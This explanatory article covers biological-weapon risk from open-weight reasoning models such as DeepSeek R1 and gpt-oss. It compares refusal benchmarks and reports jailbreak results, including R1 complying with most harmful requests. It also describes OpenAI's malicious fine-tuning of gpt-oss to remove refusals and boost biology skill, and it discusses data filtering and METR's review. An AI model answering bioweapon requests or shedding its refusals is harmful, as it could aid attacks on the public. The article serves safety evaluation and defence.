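# DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and the debate over biological risk from open-weight reasoning models

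## What open-weight reasoning models are and how their biological risk is measured

DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss are large language models that their developers, one Chinese and one American, released in 2025 for anyone to download. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They became central to a debate about whether publishing such models makes it easier to build a biological weapon. Much of that debate rests on a small number of tests. Some measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, others measure how accurate its biology is once it no longer refuses, and a few measure whether people with the model get further than people without it.

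### The two releases

DeepSeek is a research lab in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. It released R1 on 20 January 2025. In the release note, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 was on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. R1's MIT licence allows anyone to alter the model and sell the result. Within days, R1 was in the mainstream news for its price as well as its scores. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) of o1 output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*.

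DeepSeek released a revised model, R1-0528, on 28 May. It called the release "a minor version upgrade" in the model card, quoted by SemiAnalysis, but The Decoder reported that accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 79.8 to 91.4 per cent. Tests from early 2025 used the January model, while OpenAI later compared gpt-oss with the May version.

By early February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told an interviewer that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other model in his company's tests for bioweapons information. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* reprinted the remark. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on whether OpenAI would start publishing its models' weights. Altman thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the matter, but said not everyone there agreed.

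Six months later, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI, the leading American developer of closed models, had last released an open-weight language model in 2019, with GPT-2. Its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model performs close to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models, on core reasoning tests. The larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Before the release, OpenAI took the unusual step of retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it and measuring the result.

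### What a reasoning model does differently

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model begins its answer immediately. In this intermediate text, the model tries an approach, checks it and may start again. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's models received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise on mathematics and coding problems, where answers are easy to verify.

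Letting a model think for longer usually improves its answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high effort. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), going from low to high effort without tools raised the larger model's score from 50.4 to 92.5 per cent on AIME 2025, from 67.1 to 80.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 85.9 to 90.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Thinking helps most when the model has to work out the answer and least when it only has to recall it. Biology involves both kinds of task, such as finding out why an experiment failed and recalling a published fact.

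Rewarding a model for correct answers does not teach it which questions to decline, so developers have to teach that separately. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data, then trained the model to refuse a range of harmful requests.

### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts; gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them. The training data and code usually stay private, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Most people never handle a model's weights. They send text to a company's servers and receive a reply, and the company can screen requests, keep records, close an account, fix a weakness quickly or withdraw the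 model.

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, so they are not hostile to open models. They list what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. It can no longer see what people do with the model or trace misuse to a source. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It also cannot take the release back, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

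Refusals are the weakest point because they are a product of training, and further training can undo them. OpenAI warned in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals, or directly for harm, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. But someone who has retrained a model can publish the altered copy, so later users don't have to retrain it themselves.

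Open weights also benefit hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data, which can run the model on their own machines, and safety researchers whose work needs direct access to the weights. R1 was available both as a download and through DeepSeek's servers. Results from a test on the servers can be affected by any filters the company runs there, which a downloaded copy lacks.

### Refusal, capability and uplift

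A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines, which doesn't measure whether its answers are useful. A model could answer every question about bicycle repair but answer badly, for example by recommending tighter brakes to fix a slipping chain. Its refusal rate would be zero, so if bicycle repair were dangerous, it would fail every test of its safeguards even though its answers would help no one.

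Now suppose the model's developer improves it until it diagnoses faults as well as a good mechanic, and then trains it to refuse all questions about bicycles. Its refusal rate is 100 per cent, but it can still diagnose faults, and anyone who removes the refusals by retraining it, or gets round them with a jailbreak (a prompt written for that purpose), can use that ability. Even then, the model may not help the bicycle's owner, who might have found the fault just as fast with a repair manual, or might get perfect instructions and strip the thread on the first bolt. Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other means they have.

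Each quantity needs its own kind of test. Refusal is easy to measure: a tester sends a list of harmful requests and counts how many the model answers. For open weights, though, the count describes only the version the developer released, and an attacker can use a different one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study of gpt-oss, calls this the key flaw in earlier harm estimates for open-weight releases.

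To measure capability, testers first have to suppress a model's refusals, which would otherwise look like an inability to answer. They then usually rely on proxy benchmarks, which test harmless or only partly relevant skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling severe risks, commits the company to testing a version with a negligible rate of refusals, using the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it also commits to retraining the model as part of the test. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. That caution matters more when a model cannot be recalled, because people can keep improving it indefinitely.

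Uplift is the hardest of the three to establish. The direct way to measure it is to give the model to some people and not to others, set both groups the same task and compare how far they get. In biology, that means recruiting volunteers, choosing a safe task that resembles the dangerous one and, ideally, having people work in a laboratory for weeks. Developers more often ask specialists to use the model and estimate how much it would help a beginner, which gives an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

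### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the High threshold

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk its release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. A model can therefore have high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download.

A model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold for biology when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help they would not otherwise have had, and OpenAI's fixed baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts as a novice anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the definition does not cover people with no training. Helping an expert to develop a highly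 dangerous novel threat falls under a higher threshold, Critical. The harm OpenAI has in mind throughout is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a rival's release cannot move a model below High, but it can affect how OpenAI handles a model rated High. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

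OpenAI defines High in terms of uplift, but most of the evidence it uses to decide whether a model has reached that level concerns capability. It first runs automated proxy tests, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results and can ask for closer study, such as trials by experts or laboratory work. If the model is High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. The main safeguards it lists against malicious users are refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring of use, and limits on who gets access, but none of these is dependable once someone has downloaded the model. The safety of an open-weight release therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model is below the threshold, which is why Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open models should set their warning levels lower.

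OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, nineteen days before it released gpt-oss. The model was ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code for users and was available only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that the different measures can agree only loosely. The model gave no unsafe answers to the company's standard set of requests for violent illicit content. Another test used 108 questions on fixing errors introduced into common published laboratory protocols. A version of the model without refusals scored higher on this test than OpenAI's earlier models, but still below the median of 42 per cent among 19 scientists with doctorates.

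OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

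OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together push a model over the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company later treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, the same way. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

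Those safeguards apply to models on company servers. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, estimated that open models were less than a year behind. If that lag held, a capability that led a company to add safeguards one summer would be available in an open model, without dependable safeguards, by the next summer.

People disagree about whether open-weight reasoning models have made a biological attack more likely, and by how much. Some take R1's lack of refusals as a sign that the danger had already arrived. After its worst-case retraining of gpt-oss, OpenAI concluded that the release added little to what other open models could do. One objection is that many small additions can add up to a large one, which is the same reasoning OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT Agent. Sceptics doubt that any written test score reveals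 much about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

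## Tests of what DeepSeek R1 will refuse

### Anthropic's claim and its figures

Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that R1 had done worst in Anthropic's bioweapons tests. He said the tests check whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. That sounds like a test of capability, but he explained R1's result by its refusals, saying it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He gave no scores and didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked.

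He immediately added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later in 2025 or in 2026. He also did not blame open weights. Earlier in the interview, he had said that the difference between open and closed models was, for some purposes, overblown from a security perspective, because what mattered most was how powerful a model was. Weak models did not concern him in either form, and he did not want China to get a powerful one through theft or an open release. On this view, R1's lack of refusals was mainly a warning about how DeepSeek might handle more capable models later.

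Seven months later, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave refusal figures in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) describes a test with 24 expert-level questions on biological weaponisation that specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528, the May version, refused 4 of them (16.7 per cent). Two Claude 4 models, which Clark did not name, refused 13 (54.2 per cent) and 12 (50 per cent). On these figures, the Claude models answered about half the questions, although the congresswoman who had asked about R1 assumed that Claude consistently refused such requests.

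Clark also reported that R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 on Anthropic's biodefence tests. Anthropic objected that R1 answered too freely, but concluded that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. Clark still thought that a model that answered so freely could help someone with harmful aims in ways that a well-protected one would not.

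The refusal figures are weak evidence for Amodei's widely repeated claim that R1 had no blocks at all. They concern the May version, whereas he was talking about the January one, so they can't confirm the claim. If the 24 questions were a random sample of their kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate would run from about 7 to 36 per cent for R1-0528 and from about 31 to 69 per cent for the Claude model with 12 refusals. The difference between the two models is probably real, but it could be small or very large. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and in the same answers Clark urged Congress to tighten the export controls that limit DeepSeek's access to chips. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders can't check them without the questions.

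### Outside tests and DeepSeek's own account

The best-known outside test appeared at the end of January 2025, days before the Amodei interview. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and applied an automated jailbreaking method to several models. R1 blocked none of the prompts. The same method worked on 96 per cent of prompts with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and on 26 per cent with OpenAI's o1-preview. HarmBench covers harms including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment, and it groups biological weapons with chemical weapons and illegal drugs. A random draw of 50 would include only a few prompts on biology, so the result is weak evidence about bioweapons in particular.

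In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including gpt-oss. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models. The announcement combines results across all kinds of malicious request and across the American models, so it gives no separate result for biology or for gpt-oss. The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that American AI "dominates". However, the gap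 of 86 percentage points is too large to be explained by the announcement's political tone.

DeepSeek published its own assessment the same month, in the safety section of its peer-reviewed *Nature* paper on R1. It rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated overall safety as superior when the company's risk control system screened inputs and outputs. DeepSeek also acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content, that the model's better reasoning could make harmful plans more workable, and that further training of a public model could undo its protections. The risk control system runs on DeepSeek's servers, so it does not address the last of these risks.

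In a test conducted outside Anthropic, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology prompts for *RefusalBench* that any well-aligned model ought to refuse. Each asked for usable help towards an explicitly harmful goal and offered no defensive or medical reason. They put each prompt to 19 models five times, and R1 refused in 11 of its 75 trials, or 14.7 per cent. The paper does not specify which version of R1 it tested, and the questions differ from Anthropic's, but the result is close to the 16.7 per cent that Clark reported. Both tests suggest that R1 refuses some harmful requests but not most.

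Chinese commentators have accused R1's American critics of applying a double standard. The comparison figures lend some support to this charge, because the critics' complaint about R1 also applies to several Western models. In the same test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the French company Mistral's Large 3 each refused 1 of 75 trials. Two closed American models, Amazon Nova Pro and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini, refused 7 and 8, fewer than R1. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, refused all 75. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that a developer's country predicted how often its models refused ordinary research requests, although they tested too few models to detect a moderate effect.

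### Refusal testing in 2026

Tests of what models will refuse have improved since R1's release. The largest for biology comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of these when an ordinary user asks, because the answer could contribute to a catastrophe or belongs to research with a serious potential for misuse. It should answer the other 144, some of which are harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Without these 144, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

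Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models ten times, and a jury of three smaller models judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the prompts it should have refused. DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor to R1, had the lowest rate, at 5.6 per cent. The best open-weight model was gpt-oss-120b, with 47.1 per cent, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused 33.4 per cent. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models also scored low, at roughly 9 to 12 per cent.

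The strictest models do little to stop a user from getting answers, because the user can turn to another model after a refusal. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and trying five more models raised the total to only 388. Finding a willing model therefore takes no jailbreak or technical skill. The jury did not judge accuracy, and a reply counted as an answer even if it was incomplete or wrong, so Marshall and colleagues call their measure an upper limit on access to information. They did not test jailbreaks.

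In July 2026, CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biological questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. This makes jailbreak figures that count only whether a model responded, such as the 94 per cent for R1-0528, harder to interpret, because a model can comply and still leave out most of what the user wanted.

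CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines without extra filters, as a private user would. It tested the American models, all of them closed, with their companies' filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what users meet in practice, but it doesn't isolate what each model has learned to refuse. The SecureBio results show how much a company's protections can matter. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90 per cent of the prompts it should have refused, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 per cent. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger protections that Anthropic reserves for its most capable models.

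A company can also change those protections after release, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no way to update copies that people have already downloaded. When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models in July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent.

### Why gpt-oss-120b has two scores

Two testers can get quite different results from the same weights and prompts. Reflection, an American developer of open models, ran the SecureBio prompts on its own model, Beam, and on 12 others. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b a refusal score of 61.3 per cent, 14.2 percentage points above SecureBio's figure. Both teams used the March 2026 set of prompts and the model's highest reasoning setting. Neither report explains the gap, but differences between their methods narrow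 down the possible causes.

Reflection ran each prompt three times instead of ten, but with 398 prompts, chance variation between runs is far too small to explain a 14-point difference. Reflection also used a different jury, made up of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss-120b helped grade its own replies. A more generous jury should have raised other models' scores too, but GLM-5.2 gained at most 2.5 points, even though it also helped grade its own replies. SecureBio gave it 33.4 per cent, and Reflection gave every model except gpt-oss-120b, Beam and Muse Glimmer 35.9 per cent or lower.

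The most likely remaining cause is how the two teams treated empty replies. A reasoning model sometimes works through a request in its chain of thought and then returns no final answer. In that case, SecureBio's jury read the chain of thought, where it was available, and counted the request as answered if it contained the requested information. Reflection counted a blank reply as a refusal without sending it to the jury. If gpt-oss-120b often returns blank replies after reasoning, Reflection's rule would raise its score and leave most other models' scores unchanged. This is an inference, since neither team published how often the model returned a blank.

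SecureBio's rule makes more sense for a downloaded model. Anyone who runs gpt-oss-120b on their own computer can read its chain of thought, so they get any information that appears there even if the final answer is empty. The lower score is therefore probably the better guide to what a user could get just by asking.

### When a higher refusal rate is not safer

Weidener and colleagues also object, more broadly, that ranking models by how often they refuse can put them in the wrong order. Their main test has 141 protein-design requests in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes, from a harmless human one to one from a dangerous organism. A model that can tell the difference should refuse much more often for the dangerous targets. They measure this with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the most dangerous ("dual-use") targets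 minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. A score of 1 means the model refuses every dual-use request and no harmless ones, and 0 means it refuses both equally often.

| Model | Refused, harmless targets | Refused, dual-use targets | Youden's J | Refused, 15 overtly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
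| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.06 | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.00 | 14.7% |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but hardly distinguished between the two kinds of target. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but was the best at telling them apart. R1 refused none of the dual-use requests outright, although in 36 per cent of trials it gave only partial help, with caveats. A count of refusals does not include these partial answers, and nobody has yet established whether they were useful.

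Youden's J is also an imperfect measure, because the dual-use requests in the main test had a legitimate research purpose and it is debatable whether a model should refuse them at all. Nvidia's Nemotron looks almost indiscriminate by this measure, yet it refused nearly nine in ten of the overtly harmful prompts, so it may draw the line in a different place. The result for Kimi K2.6 is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's test, in which the same model refused fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts it should have refused and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The two tests used different questions, but these alone seem unlikely to explain so large a difference. At least one of the results probably depends heavily on how the testers accessed the model or classified its replies.

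The instructions that accompany a request also affect how often a model refuses. In a smaller experiment with 36 of the protein-design prompts, R1 refused none under the original neutral instruction. When Weidener and colleagues told it to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop a harmful biological agent, it refused 31.1 per cent. The same change raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from about 1 to 86.7 per cent. A company that hosts a model can set such an instruction and keep it in place, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer chooses the instructions.

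### What a refusal test can show for open weights

A refusal test is a reasonable guide to what someone with no technical skill will get from the released copy by typing in a question, and it gives some indication of how much care the developer took. A low score like R1's reveals more than a high one, because it means that almost anyone can get whatever information the model can provide. It also means that refusals will do little to distort a test of the model's capability. Anthropic's finding that R1 posed no materially new risk is therefore more informative than it would have been for a model that refused most of the questions, though it still doesn't cover what further training might add.

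A high score provides much less reassurance. CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tried only prompting. The same applies to gpt-oss-120b, whether its true score is nearer 47 or 61 per cent. Neither figure holds once someone has retrained the model, and a person who doesn't want to retrain it can ask DeepSeek-V3.1 instead.

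## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Because an attacker can retrain an open-weight model, Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They called their method malicious fine-tuning, or MFT, where fine-tuning means further training of a finished model. They trained the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology, then compared it with other models and with human experts. The reasoning was that if the model's own developer tried hard and it still stayed below the High threshold and close to models already freely available, an outside attacker would be unlikely to get much further.

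### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data, has good software for reinforcement learning and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, which seems to be more for lack of expertise than of money. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, for example, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, though it leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

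OpenAI retrained gpt-oss with the same reinforcement-learning system it uses for its commercial reasoning models, which gave its simulated attacker a better training system than almost any real attacker would have. The retraining was meant to remove refusals and improve the model's biology skills. Afterwards, the model refused close to 0 per cent of unsafe requests and did no worse on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. For biology, OpenAI had the model practise searching the web and trained it on specialist material that included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI did not publish the retrained weights.

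### The four biology tests

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with the open-weight models R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The main closed model in the comparison was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had rated below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

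OpenAI developed two of its four main tests with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting is a multiple-choice test of things that specialists know but seldom write down. An outsider would have to track down a paper's author to answer some of the questions, and only people who have tried a procedure are likely to know the answers to others. Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another language model grades them against a marking scheme. Of the four tests, Gryphon Free Response was the only one on which the released model often refused to answer.

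The other two tests are about debugging. In ProtocolQA, which OpenAI also gave ChatGPT Agent, the model answers 108 questions about correcting published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench is a similar, new test, but it uses 52 protocols that scientists with doctorates had carried out and that do not appear online, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
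|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% | 1 point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

These results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 also leads on Tacit Knowledge, so the near-final version's one-point advantage on that test was probably noise. The retrained model scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response. It scored below the baseline on both debugging tests, as did every other model in the card, including o3. On ProtocolQA, no model reached even the median expert score of 42 per cent.

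OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level even after this fine-tuning. Similar fine-tuning for cybersecurity barely improved the model, which stayed below o3 in that area too.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio tested the retrained gpt-oss on its four benchmarks, which cover practical knowledge of particular pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and questions that only a few leading specialists could answer. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a web browser.

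SecureBio's full assessment also included longer design tasks, work with software tools and manual probing by its staff. OpenAI reports in the model card that the retrained model was generally better than R1-0528 on this wider evidence, but less reliable than o3 and weaker in depth. A model can therefore match o3 on short questions but be a worse assistant on a long task.

The lead over R1-0528 is small for tests of this size. The virology benchmark had 101 questions because SecureBio left out those that depend on images, which gpt-oss can't read. A score of around 40 per cent on 101 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. Averaging four tests and giving both models the same questions reduce the uncertainty, but much of a 3 to 5 point gap could still be due to chance. OpenAI also acknowledged some uncertainty about the browsing software it had used with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen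 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them, but OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests and found both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss.

### What raised the scores

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. The released model already had much of the knowledge. The effect of refusals was clearest on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline.

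The released model seldom refused on the other three tests, so refusals can't explain much of the change there. Any gain had to come from the browser or from better biology skills. Wallace and colleagues gave the model extra practice at finding errors in protocols because it trailed experts most on debugging, but it still did not reach expert level on that task.

On the Tacit Knowledge test, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common choice, but this did not raise the score either. An attacker with more computing power would therefore gain little by repeating the same multiple-choice question, but might still benefit from using that power in other ways, such as having several copies of the model divide up a long task.

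### Filtering the training data

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's initial training data with tools first built for GPT-4o and had also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To check the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which is about equally good at general tasks but was trained without that cut. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well in biology.

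Wallace and colleagues suggested that, if so, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology. But elsewhere in the study they listed the missing documents as one reason they might have underestimated the worst case. The comparison is inconclusive because o4-mini and gpt-oss also differ in other ways. It is also weak evidence about filtering in general, since a model may learn nearly as much from half the text on a subject as from all of it.

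O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, changing only the training data. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about weapons-related biology but showed no loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, whereas existing protections added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

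More thorough filtering probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI's result. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, whereas OpenAI halved some datasets and published few details about its other filters. Scale may also matter, since gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as their models and was trained on far more text.

Even after thorough filtering, the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The attacker in OpenAI's study can combine the two, because the retrained gpt-oss can browse the web.

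### How far the comparison holds

OpenAI made two claims about gpt-oss, and the evidence for them is not equally strong. One was that the model added little to what other open models could already do. The main flaw in the comparison is that Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the three rival models and, in OpenAI's own tests, gave them no browser. Correcting this would probably have reduced gpt-oss's lead, which would have strengthened OpenAI's claim. As a partial check, they also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1 with web search.

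Both the original and the retrained gpt-oss beat all three open rivals by a statistically significant margin on TroubleshootingBench, the test closest to the problems people have in a laboratory. Retraining the rivals might have closed the gap, but OpenAI didn't try it. Even so, no model, including gpt-oss, reached the baseline set by good specialists.

The other claim, that gpt-oss stayed below High whatever an attacker did to it, is harder to support. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple. Other researchers have improved models' performance by having them keep track of long tasks and hand parts of the work to other models. OpenAI was aiming for the worst case, but gpt-oss's maximum capability could be higher than what it measured.

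Most of the tests are also proxies, and critics disagree about which way that biases the result. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discussed the release in a post, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*. One reader with laboratory experience replied that written tests miss skills such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. Another thought that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on standard benchmarks, and that it invented facts too often to be of much use. The model card gives some support to the complaint about invented facts. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, although o4-mini was nearly as bad at 75 per cent.

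Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the opposite objection in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper published by the research organisation RAND. They dispute how much unwritten know-how matters in developing biological weapons, and warn that safety assessments that rely on its importance may give false reassurance. If they are right, the shortfall on debugging is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker might manage without expert-level help. OpenAI's tests cannot resolve this disagreement, since none of them involved a person carrying out a task in a laboratory.

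Wallace and colleagues also changed the wording of their conclusion. In their 2025 abstract, they wrote that the findings had contributed to the decision to release the model. Their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing it is limited. That may well be true, but the study measured test scores, and inferring the level of harm from those scores requires judgement.

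### METR's review and the missing criteria

METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. Its recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the decision to publish its weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

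METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. In response, OpenAI improved the study by rechecking its ProtocolQA results, adding the training on protocol errors, and reporting more clearly which failures were due to refusals. The added training makes the model's shortfall on debugging more convincing, because the model had practised that skill.

It is unclear how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR reports that OpenAI counted 9, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8, including 5 of the 6 urgent ones. The discrepancy most likely comes from the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI's model card lists it as implemented, while METR considers it only partly addressed. The figures may also have been mixed up, because the card gives no separate total for METR. It reports only that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations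 from all its outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI has not published which expert baselines a model must exceed to count as High, or why. In the study, OpenAI described the decision as a holistic process that takes into account test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it had set them.

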